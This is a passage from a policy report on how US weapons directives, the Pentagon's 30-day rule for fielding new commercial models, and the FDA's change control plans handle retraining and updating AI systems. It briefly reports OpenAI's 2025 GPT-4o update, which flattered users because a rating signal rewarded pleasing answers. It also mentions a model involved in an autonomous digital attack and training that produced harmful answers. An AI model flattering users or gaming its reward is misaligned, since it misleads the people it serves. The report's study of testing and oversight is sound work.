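| Track | no | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Attack | no | no | no | – | yes |
| Abort | no | no | no | no | – |

The matrix is a good guide to retesting when programmers have written the control logic by hand. If they let the drone go straight from search to attack, to save time against moving targets, one "no" in the matrix becomes a "yes," and the testers know they have to examine attacks that skip the tracking stage. If the programmers add a state in which the drone waits for a second sensor to confirm the target, the matrix gains a row and a column.

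Suppose the drone moves from search to track whenever a trained classifier gives an object a score above 0.9 for "armored vehicle." The team retrains the classifier, and the new version gives some buses a score of 0.95. The drone still has five states and every cell in the matrix is the same, but it now tracks those buses. Someone comparing the old and new matrices would find no reason for a new test.

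Engineers could put probabilities in the matrix's cells instead, and retraining would then change the numbers. But the probability of moving from search to track depends on what is in front of the camera, and measuring it requires the same testing that the matrix is supposed to trigger. The glossary's loose definition might also allow the model's weights to count as part of the system's status. Every retraining would then create a new operating state and require tailored tests, whereas under the narrow reading, retraining a classifier would never require them.

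Other phrases in the directive fit a retrained model better. Testers must look for "other relevant changes" besides new states, although the directive gives no method for finding them. The services must also monitor whether changes to the design or the environment call for more testing to maintain enough confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements. That requirement would cover the buses, but the phrase "critical safety features" might not if a program takes it to mean only the abort command and the boundary of the search area, since both would still work.

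The directive also requires testers to confirm that the algorithms of an AI-enabled weapon can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data." Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that this can be done fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The requirement helps against drift, but a team could show that it can retrain a model in two days and still not know which cases the new version gets wrong.

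### A new season, then a new target

Suppose the senior officials approved the loitering munition for use against tracked armored vehicles in open farmland, after tests that ran from May to September. In December it starts missing vehicles because snow covers the ground. Nobody has modified the weapon, so the five criteria don't apply. The relevant clauses require the services to monitor the environment and commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval. A cautious commander might stop using the munition.

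The program then retrains the recognition model on winter images. Whether the operating environment "substantially differs" depends on the approval. If the officials approved the weapon for farmland in general, winter is arguably within scope, even though nobody tested for it. If the approval mentioned summer conditions, the new version probably needs both senior reviews. White camouflage nets could count as a new countermeasure, and the new weights could count as a new algorithm. The directive leaves all of this to judgment. The testing rule is clearer because it covers "any further changes," but the state matrix would not prompt the most important tests. These would include tests on summer scenes, because the weapon may still encounter them in spring and the winter training may have made it worse at recognizing them.

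Next the program teaches the model to recognize truck-mounted rocket launchers so the drone can attack them. The clause on intended targets applies, so the weapon needs a new senior review unless the approved target set was broad enough to include launchers. Legal review becomes more important because a launcher on a truck looks much more like a civilian vehicle than a tank does. Testers would also have to rerun the old test cases, since adding a category can make an image classifier worse at recognizing the existing ones.

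The answer is less obvious if the program instead adds an allied army's trucks as a category that the drone must never attack. The training changes the same weights and could cause the same kinds of regression as adding the launchers. But a program office could reasonably conclude that the update needs no senior review, because the intended targets stay the same and the purpose is to make the weapon safer.

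### Allen's proposal to approve the retraining process

Allen raised the problem of retraining in 2022, before the department issued the current text. He argued that if every retraining needed a senior review, "an already formidable process barrier risks unintentionally becoming an insurmountable one." With two reviews per version, a weapon retrained every month would need 24 reviews a year, each needing approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Programs would probably respond by retraining less often.

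Allen proposed that the senior review assess the update process instead of each version. Officials would decide whether the program's way of producing new training data was acceptable and whether its tests could show that an update was robust and reliable enough. They would also list the new features that would trigger another review. He compared this to how the global car industry handles software updates.

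This would settle much of the winter example, because the officials would have to decide at the start whether to allow retraining for a new season. It would also focus their attention on the data and the tests, which, unlike the weights, they can assess.

Even with an approved process, someone still needs to check that the team followed it for each version and that the results were good enough. Allen's article does not assign this job to anyone. The program office wants to field the weapon and the contractor may hold the data, which leaves the services' own test organizations and the Pentagon's independent test office as the remaining candidates.

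The process is also limited by its acceptance test, and a test of the average score would miss regressions like those Sheng and Lu counted. A list of features is similarly weak because it catches only the changes that engineers intend. The list would work better if it included results. For example, a new version could go back to the senior officials if it mistook more civilian vehicles for targets than the old one did, whatever the reason for the update.

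The 2023 text adopted part of this approach. It answers Allen's basic question by requiring a new review only for substantial changes. It lists the changes that trigger one, but as five general headings that apply to every weapon. It also requires officials to verify that monitoring and rapid reprogramming are in place. It does not require them to assess how the program will produce new training data or decide that a new version is good enough, which is the central element of the approach.

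The officials could themselves write a retraining procedure, with limits, into the approval of a particular weapon, because the scope of that approval determines which later changes need a new one. The public can't tell whether they have ever done so.

### The 2026 rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until September 3, to complete it and required a review of the directive every year after that. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues. In the week of the deadline, an opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, described the update as still to come. As of early December, there was no public report of a reissued directive, and the January 2023 text remained the latest public version. The department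 may have revised it without publishing the result.

The memorandum requires the government to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that troops depend on. This would stop a supplier from silently replacing a model, but the memorandum does not define "materially" or say what testing the government should do before it approves a change. It separately set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI, including AI already in use.

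Some members of Congress fear that a new directive will weaken the existing checks. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law, so the department could not remove them by itself. Drafts of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 also contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

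Much of the published debate is about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. The directive currently requires senior review only for weapons that attack without an operator's choice, so a program can retrain a targeting aid many times without triggering that review. If the software counted as a weapon, some of those updates could need approval from three senior officials, and Allen's warning would apply to many more programs.

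### Fewer people to order a retest

The current directive makes the Pentagon's independent test office responsible for standards on testing changes after the initial operational test, and for directing the tests of new operating states. Scanlon reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. The number of positions had recovered to 45 by September 2025. Over the same period, the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. The number of programs per civilian position still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8, not counting military staff.

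GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee those 173 programs. Staff told the auditors that they had more programs to cover, some outside their background. The reorganization also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies. However, GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected problem as a result. DOT&E's own *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more positive, stating that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and provide independent evaluations.

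Retests after an update are probably more exposed to the cuts than first tests. The law requires operational testing of major systems, but the directive lets the test office decide how much retesting a change needs, and a short-staffed office is likely to do the required work first. GAO also found that some programs were removed from the oversight list because their testing was complete. That is sensible for a weapon that won't change after testing, but a weapon with a learned model starts being retrained once initial testing ends.

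Many newer weapons are not on the list. As of February 2026, it included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" route, according to Scanlon. The directive's testing rules still apply to unlisted programs, but the services mostly decide how to meet them. The office may also find it harder to make a service accept a retest. An August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that the office lost the senior civilians who had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs.

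In October 2026, GAO reported that AI weapons projects, some of them for target recognition, did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's AI principles, one of which calls for testing over a system's entire life cycle.

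## The Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial AI models

Since January 2026, the Pentagon's target has been to field the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and its buyers are supposed to favor suppliers that can keep that pace. The rules for military software and autonomous weapons don't specify how much an update must change a system before it has to be tested again.

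### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth signed the Department of War (2026) memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, on January 9. It directs the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, to agree with vendors on a schedule for deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. Meeting that schedule is to be "a primary procurement criterion" in future model purchases.

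The memorandum treats military AI as a race that the side that adapts faster will win. It argues that commercial models improve so quickly that troops cannot rely on ones that are "months or years old," and that one good release does not help for long, so the department must be able to replace models repeatedly and at every level. It weighs the risk of delay against the risk of error and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It does not define alignment, a term researchers use for how well a system's behavior matches what people intend.

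The memorandum gives no evidence for this ranking, which is more plausible for some uses than for others. Its seven flagship projects include GenAI.mil, a portal that offers chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff, and Agent Network, which is meant to build AI agents for battle management, including the steps that lead to a strike. A wrong answer about a strike target can do more harm than one about travel expenses, but the 30-day target is the same for both uses.

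Hegseth lists testing, certification, authorizations to operate, contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing among the "blockers" that slow fielding. In a speech three days later, he said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The under secretary for research and engineering set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

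The board cannot waive the testing duties that Congress wrote into law, including the AI provisions of the 2026 defense authorization act. But Instruction 5000.87 and Directive 3000.09 are the department's own documents, so the board appears able to waive much of what they require. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memorandum does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards to replace those the board waives.

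Courtney's more practical objection is that the board deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise and creates no standing route for one service to accept a model that another has already tested. Each service sets its own standard of evidence. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers have no duty to read the Air Force's results. Courtney recommends a certification path with several tiers of assurance, which would reduce the delay while keeping the tests.

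The memorandum also requires metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and bases future funding decisions mainly on usage and mission impact. None of these metrics directly counts a new version's errors.

### What has arrived since

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The first announced upgrade came in late April 2026, when the portal added Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller 3.0 Flash (Salcedo, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, 2026). OpenAI announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the portal in February (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), and by June the company expected to launch it in early July (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*, 2026). Users got ChatGPT on August 31,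 the same day as Grok, which Hegseth had promised for January.

| Model | Starting point | Live on GenAI.mil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial release, February 2026 | Late April 2026 | Eight weeks |
| ChatGPT Mil | Announcement, February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | Nearly seven months |
| Grok | Promised for January 2026 | August 31, 2026 | Seven months after the promised month |

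Only the first row measures the interval covered by the memorandum's target. The eight-week figure comes from a Google executive quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), who cited it as proof of speed. Eight weeks is nearly twice the target, although defense users had been working with a preview for several weeks by then. The other two rows show how long it took to install a new vendor's product for the first time, and a first installation should take longer than an upgrade.

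In its first nine months, the portal had one publicly announced upgrade and gained two vendors. The number of changes may be higher. The Department of War named no model version in its launch release for ChatGPT Mil and promised further features "sequenced over time," so an outsider can't tell which model users received or when a later one replaced it.

Classified networks are further behind. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight companies that will supply AI for these networks. In May, however, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear when the companies' models would be available on them. At the end of June, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, still described extending GenAI.mil to higher classification levels as a plan.

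The delays have technical as well as bureaucratic causes. The department does not let staff put sensitive unclassified information into an ordinary commercial service, so a vendor's model has to run in a separate environment. A former defense official called the work "arduous" in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

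### Buying access to a model that someone else runs

When the Army buys a truck, the truck stays as delivered until the Army changes it, even if the manufacturer stops production. A hosted AI model, by contrast, runs on computers controlled by the vendor or a cloud company, and the customer buys the right to send it requests. The vendor decides when to train a successor, adjust the current version and shut down the old one. Vendors have a commercial reason to shut down old versions, because each one they keep available ties up expensive chips that could serve the new one.

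A buyer who approves a model by name may be approving very little, because the vendor can still change the filters, instructions and routing around it, as Abraham and Bucknall note.

The separate military environment is a partial remedy, because the transfer of new versions from the commercial service is a natural point to test them. The transfer also causes the delay, and the 30-day target pushes vendors to make it as short as possible. Google uses software to separate government work within its commercial cloud, which the company says lets it accredit products faster than rivals with physically separate data centers.

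Authorization under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, shows that a service protects customer data, but it is weak evidence about what a new model will do inside that service. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that federal agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which has FedRAMP authorization. Weeks earlier, one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack.

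The Pentagon's relationship with a supplier can also end abruptly. Anthropic's Claude was due to join GenAI.mil, but the company insisted on contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In late August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal. Teams that had built their work around Claude had to move every prompt and habit to another company's model, which was a larger change than any new release.

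### Contract terms for an update

The buyer can't freeze a hosted model itself, so it has to get the vendor to agree to do so. The most basic contract term for this is version pinning, which is of little use unless it covers the filters, instructions and routing as well as the weights. Under the 30-day target, a pin can't last long because the department has a month to deploy a successor once the vendor releases it. Pinning therefore gives testers a fixed version only briefly.

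A notice clause requires the vendor to warn the customer before a change. Its value depends on how the contract defines a change and what the notice must contain. A tester learns nothing useful from "We have improved the model." A better notice would identify the old and new versions, list changes to the surrounding software, and include the vendor's comparison of the two versions, with the categories in which the new one did worse.

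Testers can compare two versions case by case only until the older one is retired. Suppose a contract requires 60 days' notice before a version is retired, and the vendor gives notice on the day it releases the successor to the public. If the successor then takes eight weeks to reach GenAI.mil, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, testers inside the portal have four days to compare the two. The contract should count the notice period from the day the successor reaches the department.

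A right to test first lets the buyer try a new version on its own cases before users get it, and refuse it if the results are bad. The Pentagon's procurement criterion instead favors fast updates. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, expects competitions to give more weight to how often a vendor updates. A program office that refuses a release will miss the target, and the refusal will count against it in the speed metrics even if it was correct.

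Rollback needs the vendor's cooperation too, since only the vendor can keep the old version running. Rollback should also cover the tools that users have built on the model. By April, people on GenAI.mil had created more than 100,000 AI agents, many by describing what they wanted in ordinary language. Each agent consists largely of instructions adjusted until one particular model followed them. Replacing that model affects every agent at once, and few of their makers are likely to have a set of test cases. If the new version broke 2% of the agents, more than 2,000 tools would stop working properly, and some of those would still produce plausible output.

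OMB Memorandum M-25-22, the April 2025 guidance on buying AI, supports several of these terms, including rollback. It also asks agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a service they already use. But it sets no minimum notice period or number of test cases, so each contracting officer has to decide these.

The guidance also exempts AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law counts classified networks as national security systems, but generally not systems for routine administration, such as payroll and logistics. M-25-22 therefore probably covers ChatGPT Mil when a logistics office uses it for paperwork, but not a model from the same company on a classified network, where mistakes are likely to matter more. The department can still write the same terms into its classified contracts.

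### When the newer version is worse

The memorandum describes frontier models as becoming smarter and more robust every day. On average they are, but a vendor can still release a worse version despite good test results, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On April 25 the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later, which took about a day.

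OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the other results. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One probable cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded pleasing answers.

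A government buyer relying on the same tests would also have accepted the update, but waiting two weeks would have avoided the problem because millions of ordinary users found the fault within days. This gives the department a reason to use most of its 30 days even when its own tests finish early. Waiting only helps with faults that ordinary users notice, so it would not have caught a decline in summarizing maintenance logs or reading military abbreviations.

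Smaller losses come with ordinary releases too. Every update that Sheng and Lu examined broke some tasks that the old version had handled.

Changing vendors can also bring losses, which makes "latest and greatest" hard to apply as a buying criterion. A defense official told Nextgov/FCW that they preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work. This is one user's preference, not a test result, but anyone who shares it would lose something by moving entirely to either product.

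The department nevertheless wants vendors to be easy to replace. The memorandum orders program managers to insist on modular designs in which components can be replaced at commercial speed, and an official told Vincent that the department is building its systems to avoid dependence on one supplier. A modular design makes it technically simple to replace a model, but the new model may still behave differently from the old one.

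### What fits into 30 days

Automated tests with known answers fit easily within 30 days. A team could run the old and new versions on 10,000 stored questions in a day or two, count the regressions and sort them by subject. It could also check that the new version still refuses requests it should refuse, resists known attacks, and works with the agents that users rely on most. The team needs to have these test cases ready before the release, so a standing test set is more valuable than any single round of testing.

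Tests that need human graders are harder to fit into 30 days. Supporting a claim of fewer than one serious error per 1,000 answers takes 2,995 answers with no serious errors. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, testing one kind of task takes about 500 hours, or three people working full time for the whole month. Checking only the cases where the two versions disagree would save most of that effort for yes-or-no decisions. It would save much less for written summaries, because two versions almost never produce the same wording, and somebody must decide whether each difference matters.

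Some evidence takes more than 30 days to gather, however many people the department assigns. Testers have to watch staff use a new version for months to learn how they adapt to it and whether they start trusting it where they shouldn't. Testing a model that helps plan operations requires an exercise with real units, which commanders schedule far ahead. Testers may also need new government data that the vendor has not trained on, and collecting and labeling it can take longer than the time between releases.

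The security work must fit into the same month. Authorizations usually take much longer, and Stanley has said they can take up to two years (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The department is piloting AI agents that complete the compliance paperwork. Continuous authorization could also help, if it covers the portal and lets new models enter without a new signature. Either measure would free time that the department could use to test how the models behave.

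### The risks of an old model

Stanley instead concluded from the two-year wait that a model may be out of date before anyone can use it. An old model keeps making errors that its successor has fixed, lacks recent information and may be open to attacks the vendor has since learned to block. Users may also abandon it. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* repeats a defense official's complaint that early GenAI.mil tools were less capable than NIPRGPT, an older in-house chatbot. Federal News Network reported that military users were slow to give up Anthropic's products because the products were widely considered better. Staff who find the approved tool poor may paste their work into an unapproved one.

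An office can estimate how many extra errors a delay causes. In the earlier example of 1,000 test cases, an update fixed 30 failures and caused 20 new ones. If an office handles 1,000 such cases a day, keeping the old version produces ten more errors a day than switching would, or 600 over a 60-day delay. Testing is still worth the delay if the 20 new failures are much more harmful than the 30 old ones, for example because they affect medical supplies while the old ones affect meeting notes. An office can't know whether the new failures are more harmful until somebody has compared the versions.

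Defense users could try Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview in the weeks before its full launch. The department could extend that practice by offering each new model as an option within 30 days, keeping the previous one as the default, and switching each use to the new model after comparing the two on it. Memo drafting might switch in a week and battle planning after an exercise. The memorandum does not define "deployed," so an optional release could arguably meet the target, provided the contract requires the vendor to keep the older version running until the last use has switched.

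## The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including software that reads scans or monitors patients. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterward. A company normally needs to submit a new application for a significant change. But since the end of 2022, the law has let companies ask the FDA to approve a list of future changes, and a method for making and testing them, along with the device. Allen proposed something similar for retrained weapons, and the FDA's experience gives some evidence of how the idea works in practice.

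### The ordinary rule for changes

Most AI devices carry moderate risk and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices go through the De Novo process. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

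The maker of a 510(k) device must file again before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A device with premarket approval needs a supplement for nearly any change that affects safety or effectiveness. By the end of 2024, the 1,678 devices with premarket approval had accumulated 53,315 supplements, or about 32 each, according to figures in Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues' *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025).

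The FDA usually treats retraining as a significant change. In its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the agency expected many AI updates to involve new training data or a new model architecture. Under its existing software guidance, both would need review before release. The guidance thus addressed whether retraining requires a new review, which Directive 3000.09 leaves open for weapons, but the reviews were slow. In 2024 the median 510(k) clearance for an AI device took 151 days, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). If a maker retrained its model once a year and each version took that long, a finished update would be waiting for clearance about 40% of the time.

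Almost all AI devices on the market are therefore locked, meaning they give the same output for the same input and don't change with use. A locked model avoids the paperwork but is exposed to drift.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

In its 2019 paper, the FDA proposed that makers submit two documents with a new device. The first would describe how the maker expected the software to change, as a "region of potential changes" around the original. The second would explain how the maker would collect data and retrain, test and release each version.

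That proposal was broader than the system the FDA later adopted. It would have let some plans cover a change of use, such as from flagging early signs of a disease to helping doctors make a definitive diagnosis. A plan could also have added a new group of patients. But it could not have covered a large increase in risk, such as turning software that tracks healing scars into software that diagnoses melanoma. The FDA also expected makers to send it periodic reports on their updates and the device's performance, and it warned that it might need new legal powers.

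Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker doesn't need a new 510(k) or a premarket approval supplement for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The section covers all medical devices, not only those that use AI. The FDA regards it as self-executing, so makers could submit plans without waiting for regulations.

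The section also keeps unreviewed updates from lowering the standard that competing products must meet. When a company uses a device with a plan as its predicate, it must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally cleared. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023. It finalized the guidance in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, then reissued it under the same title in August 2025 with the same three-part plan. The guidance doesn't bind device makers, who may propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

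### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA advises makers to include only a few changes, each specific enough to test. For each one, the maker states whether people or software will carry out the update, whether all customers will get the same version, and roughly how often updates will come.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

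- Data management covers how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep test cases away from the developers. If the maker plans to reuse a test set, it should explain how it will prevent developers from gradually learning what the set contains.
- Retraining practices identify which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining, for example a certain amount of new data or evidence of drift.
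- Performance evaluation sets the measures, the statistical tests and the passing scores in advance.
- Update procedures cover how the maker will release the new version, tell users what has changed, revise the labeling and monitor the device afterward.

The performance evaluation should compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If a plan only required each version to be within two percentage points of its predecessor's sensitivity, four updates that each lost a point and a half would all pass, and the device would end up six points less sensitive than the one the FDA reviewed.

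If a version misses its passing score, the maker must record the failure and may not release the change. The maker may test again if its own root-cause analysis finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the original device and describes how the changes affect one another and what they do together. This is probably the hardest part to write for a learned system, because the maker has to predict the combined effect of updates before training any of them. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code produced harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which shows how badly such a prediction can fail. In practice, the tests in the protocol have to catch the effects that the assessment misses.

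### Which changes qualify

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA expects three main types:

- improvements in measured performance, from retraining on new data of the same kind and for the same patients
- new inputs or compatible equipment, such as scanners from another manufacturer
- some changes in use, such as better performance for a subgroup of the patients already covered

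The statute requires every planned change to keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also stay substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA also generally excludes changes to the indications for use, which state the condition and the patients a device is for. It reasons that it can't easily judge in advance whether a device will be safe for an untested use. The FDA will consider narrow exceptions, such as adding a second device that the software may work with.

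A plan can in principle cover automatic updates, in which software retrains and replaces the model without a human decision. The FDA considers these updates more complex, suggests that makers set firm limits on how far the software may change, and urges makers to talk to its reviewers first. None of the six worked examples in the 2024 guidance involves a model that updates itself.

Site-specific updates, which give different hospitals different versions, are also eligible. The maker must explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labeling should describe the version each user has.

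An experiment in Wu, Wu and colleagues' *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) shows why a maker might want local versions of a model. The team trained models to find a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from three US hospital systems and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model trained on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.645 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 Boston images raised that score to 0.883 but lowered its score on the NIH images from 0.835 to 0.691.

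In all six pairings of hospitals, fine-tuning raised the score at the new site, by 0.075 on average, and lowered it at the old site, by 0.176 on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that regulators should let a maker keep several validated versions under one device. The losses might have been smaller if the team had mixed old images into the new training, and the experiment used only one type of model. Still, the result is a warning for any plan that sends the same retrained model to every customer after testing it mainly on the newest data.

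### An alarm for intensive care

One hypothetical example in the guidance is intensive care software that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. Too many false alarms lead nurses to ignore the device, so the maker plans to reduce them by retraining the model on more data. The plan requires a statistically significant drop in false alarms, and sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the software detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

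The maker then collects data, retrains and tests as the protocol specifies. False alarms fall significantly, and sensitivity passes the non-inferiority test. The maker updates the labeling, tells users and keeps the evidence in its own records. It can release the new version without sending anything to the FDA.

The guidance leaves the numbers blank, but invented ones show what the sensitivity test involves. Let *D* be the share of real episodes on which the old and new versions disagree, and let *m* be the margin. If the two versions are in fact equally sensitive, the number of episodes that gives the maker an 80% chance of passing, at 95% confidence, is approximately

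n = 6.2 × D / m²

If the margin is two percentage points and the two versions disagree on 4% of episodes, the maker needs to run both versions on about 620 episodes. If it tested the versions on separate groups of patients, and each version detected 90% of episodes, it would need about 2,800 episodes per version.

Of those 620 episodes, the versions would disagree on about 25. The new version would catch roughly 12 that the old one missed and miss roughly 12 that the old one caught. The new version would probably pass, because the test measures only the net difference. The guidance recommends testing high-risk subgroups and known difficult cases, but it sets no limit on regressions. The closest it comes is an appendix question about whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences.

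In the guidance's second scenario, the maker retrains the model and finds that it performs as before but can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker has to file a new submission to advertise this, because its plan never mentioned prediction and contains no method for testing it. A new claim matters even if the software is identical, since it changes how doctors respond to the alarm. A doctor who trusts a prediction may start treating a patient who is still stable. The example also shows a limit of planning, because the maker discovered the most valuable result of its retraining by accident.

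### When a maker departs from its plan

The maker initially decides whether an update fits its plan, although it can ask the FDA's reviewers. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rule applies. If the plan lists the change but the maker can't follow the protocol, it will probably still need a new submission. In another of the guidance's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings exactly as planned, but has to use a different method to decide what the correct settings were. This changes the meaning of the passing scores the FDA agreed to, so the company must file again.

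Releasing a significant change outside the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded," which are legal terms for products that a company may not sell. The FDA can seize such devices or ask a court for an injunction. A maker may leave its plan unused or file a new submission instead. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

Much therefore depends on the maker's quality system, its internal procedures for controlling design and production. The FDA must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the quality system breaks the rules. For a 510(k) device, it can refuse a plan for that reason only if the violation is substantially likely to create a serious health risk. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, so the stricter check applies to few of them.

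### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

The team also checked what the public can learn about each plan. Of the 43 devices, 90% had a published list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. All four were available for 31 devices (72%). The FDA's reviewers see much more than these public summaries, but a hospital considering one of the other 12 devices can't fully tell what the supplier may change or how it will test the changes. Among plans that described notification, 70% relied on changes to the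 labeling or instructions and 33% on messages in the software itself, which a radiologist is more likely to notice.

Other researchers have counted differently. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers radiology alone, up to April 2026.

| Source | Period | AI devices with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 43 of 794 |
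| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 2024 | 28 of 168 (16.7%) |
| Carvalho and colleagues | Up to the end of 2024 | 15 |
| *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* | Up to April 2026 | 34, radiology only |

These counts can't all be right if they use the same definition. Carvalho and colleagues' total for all years up to 2024 is lower than the 28 in the row above it for 2024 alone. The radiology study found 22 plans cleared in 2025, and 22 plus 28 exceeds Dabek and colleagues' total for three years. Poor records may be part of the reason, since the FDA's public database didn't match the device's own summary for 9 of the 34 radiology devices. Even by the highest count, five out of six new AI devices in 2024 had no plan.

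Use is rising, at least in radiology, where 22 of the 34 plans date from 2025, the first full year after the final guidance.

### How often makers retrain their devices

A plan is mainly useful to a maker that intends to update its device. Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's records for 416 AI devices approved up to July 2023. They found that 101 (24%) had received at least one update, but only six (1.4%) reported retraining on new data. The reports gave little detail, and one company said only that it had retrained its algorithm "on a larger database."

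| Reported update, among the other 95 updated devices | Devices |
|---|---|
| New or additional prediction task | 55 |
| Changes outside the model, such as the interface or hardware | 37 |
| Unspecified change to the model | 22 |
| New type of input | 21 |
| New model design | 13 |
| New target population | 5 |

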